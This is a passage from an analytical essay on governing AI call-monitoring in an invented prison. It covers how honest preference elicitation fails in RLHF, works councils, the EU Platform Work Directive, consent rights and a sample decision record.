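where the loss measures how badly the model fits a group's recorded preferences. If every objector hides, a model that favours full monitoring fits the prisoners' records well, so the training has no reason to raise their weight.

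Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a compromise that maximizes the weighted average while limiting the harm to any individual or group:

maximize Σ w u(x), provided that every group's score is at least h

If h is 4 and everyone answers honestly, only limited monitoring qualifies. If half the objectors hide their objections, full monitoring appears to give prisoners a score of 4.5, so it qualifies too. A fixed limit on what the prison may do would not change with the reported scores.

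### Rules that make lying pointless

The worst-off rule can also reward people for lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves this for MaxMin-RLHF with two labellers. One values option a at 1/2 and option b at 3/4, while the other values them at 1/2 and 3/8. If both are honest, the rule chooses a, because its lowest value (1/2) is higher than b's (3/8). If the first labeller pretends that a is nearly worthless to her, the rule chooses b and she gains 1/4.

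Staff in the prison could do the same by scoring limited monitoring at 2 instead of 7. Its worst-off score would then fall to 2, and full monitoring would win with 3.

Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting. In the version that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, every person must satisfy

expected utility after an honest report ≥ expected utility after any other report

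Random dictatorship, which draws one person by lot and follows that person's preferences, is one rule that meets this condition. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a person's answer matters only if they are drawn, and the rule then does what they asked for. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can get the same expected results from a single model, without drawing lots each time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, which limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, and concludes that every group will at least name its favourite option truthfully.

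That last prediction fails for frightened prisoners, because they hide their favourite option. A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to lie to get a better outcome, but it doesn't remove the fear of being punished for an honest answer.

The reward for honesty may also be tiny. Under random dictatorship, an objector has 1 chance in 1,200 of deciding the matter, and getting no monitoring instead of full monitoring is worth 8 points to him. An honest answer is therefore worth 8 / 1,200, or about 0.007 points. If he thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that objecting will lose him a prison job worth 10 points to him, the expected loss is 0.01 points, so he does better to hide his objection. He might still answer honestly on principle, but because the rule itself gives him very little reason to, even a strategyproof rule needs a secret ballot that prisoners believe is secret.

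### Democratic alignment and its critics

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares letting moral experts set an AI system's rules with letting the people affected set them. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, so nobody can justify the rules simply by showing that they are correct. Giving everyone affected a say might instead provide a political justification, and so prevent the rules from coercing people illegitimately.

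Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this argument always works. It requires, among other things, that an AI system's rules can coerce people and that taking part in the decision makes the coercion legitimate. The first condition is easier to meet in a prison than with a chatbot that users can close, but the second is harder to meet there because a vote cast in fear lends little legitimacy. They favour combining expert judgement with public participation.

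They also distinguish deciding what the rules should be from building them into a system, and they count RLHF as part of the building. Training a model on prisoners' labels therefore does not give prisoners a vote on the rules, especially if the managers have already chosen the goal.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want people to have a say throughout development, starting with whether to build the system at all. They count everyone affected as a stakeholder and accept that some groups may need more weight than others. They think that decision should itself be democratic, perhaps made by a deliberative council with expert advisers. If the prison's managers picked the council's members, they would in effect be picking the weights. An outside body could instead draw prisoners and staff by lot and invite an advocacy group to speak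 for families.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue against aligning AI with collected preferences because biases in who responds and how they answer remain however large the sample grows. They would rather train AI systems on explicit principles and use observations of people to correct the systems after deployment. This would stop false survey answers from shaping the model at the start, but the later corrections would have the same problem if they relied on complaints that prisoners were afraid to make.

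In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that people often want things that harm their societies, even when they state their wishes honestly. They propose training AI to be competent within fixed requirements of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Differences in people's values would matter only in choosing among options that meet those requirements. They also criticize Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to have stakeholders negotiate standards, because parties who already accept corruption or deceit might agree to more of it.

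Kazeev and Phan's requirements would forbid monitoring software from inventing an alert or misreporting what a prisoner said, which protects prisoners whether or not they dare to ask for it. But if the law lets the prison monitor every call, the requirements could allow it to monitor all calls, some or none, and Kazeev and Phan would leave that choice to people's values. The managers would still need candid scores from the prisoners and a rule for combining them with the staff's scores.

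## Supplying a missing refusal: fixed limits, group vetoes and ways out

A customer who refuses a product protects himself from it, and if enough others do the same, the seller has to improve or withdraw it. A prisoner who cannot refuse phone monitoring has no such protection, and surveys won't provide it if objectors hide their objections, however the answers are combined. The authorities can bar some uses outright, let a group refuse on behalf of its members, or give individuals a way out later. Each of these options does part of what refusal does, and each can fail.

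### Uses that no vote can approve

A fixed limit restricts what a deployer may do to people, and no count of preferences can override it. The managers of the invented prison might rule that the software must never process a call between a prisoner and his lawyer, and that nobody may lose anything for declining a survey, a trial or a voiceprint.

Adding up preferences can give the wrong answer about lawyers' calls even if everyone is honest. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 prisoners are fighting court cases. If these calls were monitored, each of the 30 would lose 9 points, because they could no longer discuss their defence by phone. The other 970, who suspect that gangs pass messages through crooked lawyers, would each gain 1 point. The net gain is 970 − (30 × 9) = 700 points, so the total favours monitoring. But a right to prepare a defence in private is worth little if it lasts only while other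 people find it convenient, and any of the 970 may need a lawyer next year.

Article 7 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets limits of this kind for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. A platform's automated systems may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work, or predict whether someone will exercise a right such as joining a union. The bans apply from the start of recruitment, and Article 7 contains no exception for workers who agree.

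That last feature can seem paternalistic. A prisoner with a simple case might gladly let the prison hear his lawyer's calls in return for free calls home, and a fixed limit stops him. But the offer would also affect prisoners who turned it down. If 25 of the 30 accepted, the other five would seem to have something to hide, and officers might treat them accordingly. Banning the offer protects those five, and doesn't imply that the 25 have misjudged their own interests. The 25 still lose the free calls, so the managers should consider giving everyone those calls without the condition. A limit is harder to defend when a person's choice affects only himself, as when a prisoner wants a recording of his own call to use in an appeal.

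Limits can also give little protection in practice. In 2015 The Intercept obtained records of more than 70 million prisoners' calls made through Securus's phone service, including what appeared to be at least 14,000 recorded conversations with lawyers. Securus said it had found no evidence that such conversations were recorded without the participants' knowledge and consent. But if staying on the line after a warning counts as consent, a limit on recording without consent doesn't protect anyone who goes ahead with the call.

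A ban's wording also affects what it covers. Article 7 bans comparing a worker's face with a database of people to identify him, but it seems to leave platforms free to check a courier's selfie against his own earlier photograph.

### Works councils in Germany

A group can refuse a system without any member having to object openly. German employees can elect a works council by secret ballot in workplaces with at least five permanent staff. Under Section 87 of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The courts apply this rule to any technology suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, even an update to Microsoft Office needs the council's involvement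 in principle.

When the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a decision that replaces the missing agreement. The council therefore has less than a full veto. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer* describes the power as a right of defence, which gives the council a say in what form a system takes once the employer has decided to introduce it.

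Much of the council's bargaining power comes from delay. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a court can block a monitoring tool, or suspend one already in use, until the employer has completed the process. The court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. When a council has to assess AI, the Act treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays for the expert.

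One German employer used video to check that staff kept their distance during the pandemic, and sent the images abroad for anonymisation. The IOE, an international employers' organization, reported that a court found the employer had violated the works council's rights. The aim of protecting health did not entitle the employer to leave the council out.

A works council can also lose a case even when the court accepts its argument. The *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024) of the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, concerned headsets that a clothing chain had introduced in its shops. All users in a shop, including the managers, could hear one another. One shop had more than 200 employees and planned to use about 34 headsets. Its works council asked the court to stop their use until the council had agreed.

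The court held that the headsets were monitoring technology even though the system could not record anything. Some employees wore them voluntarily, but they could not avoid being monitored by taking them off, because a manager might infer that they were not working. The council still lost. An IT department in Dublin ran the system for the whole company, so the decision belonged to the central works council, which had already agreed.

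The question of who belongs to the group has also left some app-managed workers without a council of their own. Eurofound's *Germany* (2026) summarizes three rulings from January 2026 on food couriers in cities where the company had no local managers. The court held that these couriers could not elect separate councils and belonged with the central operation or the nearest city that had managers. It sensibly wanted councils to deal with managers who had real authority, but a courier managed through an app may end up with a representative in another city.

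Employers can avoid needing the council's consent by making a tool optional. A Hamburg court ruled in January 2024 that an employer did not need that consent to let staff use ChatGPT voluntarily through private accounts, according to Bird & Bird's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils when Employees use AI*. The ruling makes sense if employees who decline lose nothing. But if colleagues who use the tool set the pace for everyone else, using it may not stay voluntary for long.

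An employer can also corrupt the people who hold the veto. In 2008 a court convicted Klaus Volkert, the former chairman of Volkswagen's works council, after the company secretly paid him almost €2 million in bonuses. Domination by colleagues is probably more common, since office staff can outvote the warehouse staff whom the software tracks. The Act reduces this risk with proportional representation and guaranteed seats for whichever sex is in the minority.

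Employers also have complaints. The law firm Luther argues that some councils obstruct technology just to exercise their rights. German employers were pressing for reform in September 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (2026), and the governing coalition wants to speed up the introduction of AI at work. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that by December, employers and unions had agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities but not on the role of co-determination.

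If the invented prison were a private company in Germany, its 200 staff could elect a council of seven, but its prisoners probably could not vote. The Act does not count people as employees if they work mainly for their "rehabilitation, moral improvement or education", which is the main purpose of many prison jobs.

### Consultation under the Platform Work Directive

Workers' representatives have a weaker power under the European Union directive. A platform must inform and consult them before it introduces or substantially changes an automated system, but it can go ahead over their objections. It must also ask workers for their views when it assesses the risks to their data, and involve their representatives in a review at least every two years. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country pays for the representatives' expert.

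The directive also makes objecting safer. Platforms must give workers a private channel for talking to each other and to their representatives, and may not monitor it. If a courier presents facts suggesting that the platform dismissed him for using his rights, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. A prison could adopt that rule for prisoners who lose a job soon after complaining, since they rarely have access to the records that would prove a reprisal.

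There are no results to judge yet. All but four of the 27 member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for national laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

An Italian case under the older data protection law suggests what enforcement could achieve. In November 2024 the national authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million. It found that the company had tracked couriers' locations even when they were not working, and it barred the company from using facial recognition to verify them. Because an outside regulator intervened, no courier had to risk his income by refusing to be tracked.

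Platforms can try to choose whom they negotiate with. In 2021 a court in Florence ruled against Deliveroo for ending the contracts of riders who refused a collective agreement that the platforms had signed with one union. Rival unions considered that union too friendly to the companies. Platforms could still try to choose their negotiating partner under the directive, because governments may let employers and unions negotiate different arrangements for consultation.

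Subcontracting creates another gap, because the company that employs a courier may not control the app. The directive requires equal protection for these workers. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) go further in *Employees without Employers*, supporting a proposal from Germany's upper house to make food delivery platforms employ couriers directly.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have the strongest claim to refuse as a group. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, states must consult them in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. "Free" means without coercion or manipulation. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether a state that has sincerely sought consent may proceed without it. The wording is firmer on moving people from their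 land, which may not happen without their consent.

Village assemblies in India vetoed a bauxite mine. The company Vedanta wanted to mine the Niyamgiri hills, which the Dongria Kondh people consider sacred. In 2013 the Supreme Court, relying on a national forest rights law, told village assemblies to consider how the mine would affect their rights, including their right to worship. The state government selected 12 villages out of more than 100, and campaigners accused it of trying to fix the result. A district judge attended the meetings, and all 12 assemblies rejected the mine. In January 2014 the environment ministry refused permission for it.

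A company can also look for more agreeable representatives. At Mount Canatuan in the Philippines, traditional leaders of the Subanon people complained that consent to a gold mine had come from a council of elders that did not represent them. Even when a council is genuine, senior men may speak for women and younger people who would lose more.

Prisoners are not a people with their own land and institutions, so they cannot simply claim the same right. But requiring consent beforehand would help in a prison, because prisoners consulted after a five-year contract is signed can decide little beyond the wording of the notice beside the phones.

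### Who should hold a prisoners' veto

The inmates' council at Vacaville could veto research, so a prison can give prisoners this power, but the example doesn't show whom they should trust with it. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 prisoners in the invented prison object to monitoring, and the prisoners elect a council of seven that splits four to three against it. The managers could reverse the council's decision by winning over one member with a better job or an earlier transfer. To reverse a vote of all the prisoners, they would have to change 101 votes.

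A secret ballot of everyone is therefore harder to buy, and an outside body should run it. The council could still question the vendor and work out alternatives before the vote. Gang leaders could tell people how to vote under either arrangement, but a secret ballot makes it hard for them to check who obeyed.

A majority veto also doesn't protect a minority. The 30 men with court cases could lose a ballot as easily as a headcount, so they still need the fixed limit. And if most prisoners vetoed a tool that would protect a few from violence, the managers would still have a duty to protect those few by other means.

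### Exit, voice and the private line

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to a failing organization by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. The threat of exit makes managers more likely to listen, but actual exit can weaken voice. Hirschman thought Nigeria's state railway performed badly partly because dissatisfied customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who would have complained most had left, and the railway could survive on public money without them.

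An unmonitored phone line gives prisoners a partial way out. If the managers offered it only to trusted prisoners, they might silence the people best able to argue for everyone else. The line should be open to all, and it must be as good as the monitored service. Suppose a prison has 50 phones, and 600 prisoners want privacy while 400 don't. If only five phones are private, 120 people share each of them, while about nine share each monitored phone. Long queues would push people back to monitored calls, which the managers could mistake for approval. With 30 private phones and 20 monitored ones, 20 people would share each phone.

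The prison could avoid separate queues by switching monitoring off for every number it has checked, whichever phone the prisoner uses. It would then have to check numbers quickly and give reasons for rejecting any, or only people the security office liked would get the private service.

Deletion lets someone withdraw after the fact. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood that it was for research on diabetes. Researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the remaining samples, but it could not undo the published research.

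An AI model raises the same problem, because deleting a recording does not remove what the model has learned from it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete photos from closed accounts and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A prison contract should specify what happens to voiceprints, transcripts and models. German works councils may have trouble securing such terms through conciliation. A court in Hesse held that they have no enforceable right of co-determination over data protection duties, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law*.

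Appeal to an outside body helps when a system has already harmed someone. Under the Platform Work Directive, a worker can ask for a review of an automated decision, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks, but it conducts the review itself. A worker who wants an independent judgment needs the separate dispute procedure that each state must provide. In the invented prison, the outside body should be able to hear the recording that triggered an alert, and any punishment should wait for its ruling, though staff could still act at once to protect someone in danger.

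If monitoring ends on a fixed date unless it is renewed, the managers must show why it should continue, instead of prisoners having to organize to end it. But renewal can become routine. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it put an end date on 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it repeatedly extended the other two before letting them lapse in 2020. For expiry to be more than a formality, the invented prison would need someone other than its managers to approve each renewal.

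### What custody requires and what it does not

A prison service that says it never needed prisoners' consent to monitoring can object to a veto on the same grounds. For example, a man who has threatened a witness should not be able to block the measure that stops him from doing it again.

This is right about measures that custody requires. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2024), which is guidance rather than binding law, allows prisons to limit prisoners' privacy when the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate and serves a legitimate aim. It does not require consent. The recommendation calls for consulting prison services about what their staff need from AI, but has no similar provision for prisoners.

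Yet the same conditions limit what a prison can justify as security. Under the recommendation, prisons should use AI for security only when strictly necessary, and should further process personal data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Blocking a prisoner's calls to a witness he has threatened meets that standard. Using his calls home to train a commercial product is an added use, because the prison could hold him just as safely without it. Managers can block the calls without his agreement, but to train the product they need permission that he can refuse without losing anything.

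Under this division, prisoners could veto added uses by a vote that binds the managers. Their vote on custody could be advisory, but the managers would still have to answer their objections.

The line is harder to draw when a prison trains a model for its own use. Texas could argue that the Securus model trained on its prisoners' calls could not recognize local slang without local recordings. That is a plausible security reason for a model used only in Texas, if transcripts from closed investigations would not be enough, but it does not justify a product for other customers. Securus has also been testing a broader model at locations it will not name, according to Prison Phone Justice, and Futurism adds that its recordings reportedly include calls from immigration detention centres. Even if a detainee's calls might help a prison elsewhere, that does not make them necessary to his own custody.

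The vendor can reasonably reply that if every prison kept its recordings to itself, all of them might have worse software, and some threats would go unnoticed. This is a reason to seek recordings from people who can freely agree, such as former prisoners who are no longer on parole, and to pay them. If too few agree, prisons may have to accept a less accurate tool.

Money can make the distinction even harder to draw. Suppose the vendor offers to halve the price of calls if it may train on them. Cheaper calls help prisoners stay close to their families, which helps them rebuild their lives after release. But if saving money were enough to make a use part of custody, the prison could sell almost any information about its prisoners. The managers should treat the discount as payment for an added use and give it to prisoners who refuse the training too.

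Public health is a harder case. The Marshall Project reports that at least three American states used Verus to search calls for mentions of coronavirus to try to track outbreaks. Prisons have a duty to protect people from infection, and tests were scarce early in the pandemic. But a prisoner who feared isolation could avoid detection by not telling his family he was ill. A short emergency use might have been defensible while staff had no better way to find cases, but searching calls was no longer strictly necessary once they could test people.

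Prison managers may never make these distinctions if the uses come bundled in one contract. The Marshall Project also found that many large phone providers have made AI monitoring a default part of their service. A prison that signs up for such a service may accept several added uses without anyone deciding on them.

### A decision record for the example prison

German employers with more than 100 staff must give written reasons when they reject a works council's proposals for protecting jobs. The managers of the invented prison could accept a similar duty for AI. Suppose they choose limited monitoring from the three options they scored earlier, and four prisoners used unchecked numbers to threaten witnesses last year. Their record might look like this:

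| Entry | What the managers record |
|---|---|
| Choice | From 1 February 2027, the software monitors only calls to numbers the prison has not checked |
| Uses barred | Processing lawyers' calls, penalizing anyone for making private calls, and training products for other customers |
| Reasons | Four threats to witnesses last year; full monitoring would also cover calls to checked numbers, where the prison found no threats |
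| Prisoners' objection overruled | 600 prisoners preferred no monitoring, which won the headcount by 6.17 to 5.33; the managers put the witnesses' safety first |
| Staff's objection overruled | Staff scored full monitoring at 9 and limited monitoring at 7; the extra convenience does not justify monitoring every family |
| Ways out | A decision on each number within seven days, appeal to an outside panel, and deletion of recordings after 90 days unless a case is open |
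| Review date | The panel starts its review on 1 November 2027; monitoring ends on 31 January 2028 unless the panel renews it |
| Signs that reopen the decision early | Any lawyer's call processed; any reprisal; a new use or major software update; one number in ten waiting more than seven days; calls down by a tenth; a confidential request from 50 prisoners |

The threshold of 50 is 5 per cent of the prisoners, the same share of employees needed to put an issue on a works council's agenda in Germany. Prisoners should send their requests to the panel, so that the managers never see a list of names.

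The managers have overruled most of the prisoners on security grounds, so they should not describe this decision as one that prisoners support. Recording plainly that they overruled them lets the panel judge whether the grounds were good enough.

The panel may have little evidence after a year. If each prisoner makes one call a day and a fifth of calls go to unchecked numbers, the software will monitor 73,000 calls. LEO Technologies reports about one notable incident per 30,000 calls, which would mean two or three in the year. Even if the software worked exactly as advertised, there would be about a 9 per cent chance of no incidents. Calls to unchecked numbers may produce more incidents than average, but the panel would still be judging the software on a handful of cases.

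Staff should therefore record how they responded to each alert, how long that took and whether they already knew of the danger. If the software found two threats that officers had already heard about from the witnesses, managers would have a weak case for renewing it. Finding one threat that nobody else had noticed would be a much better reason to keep it.
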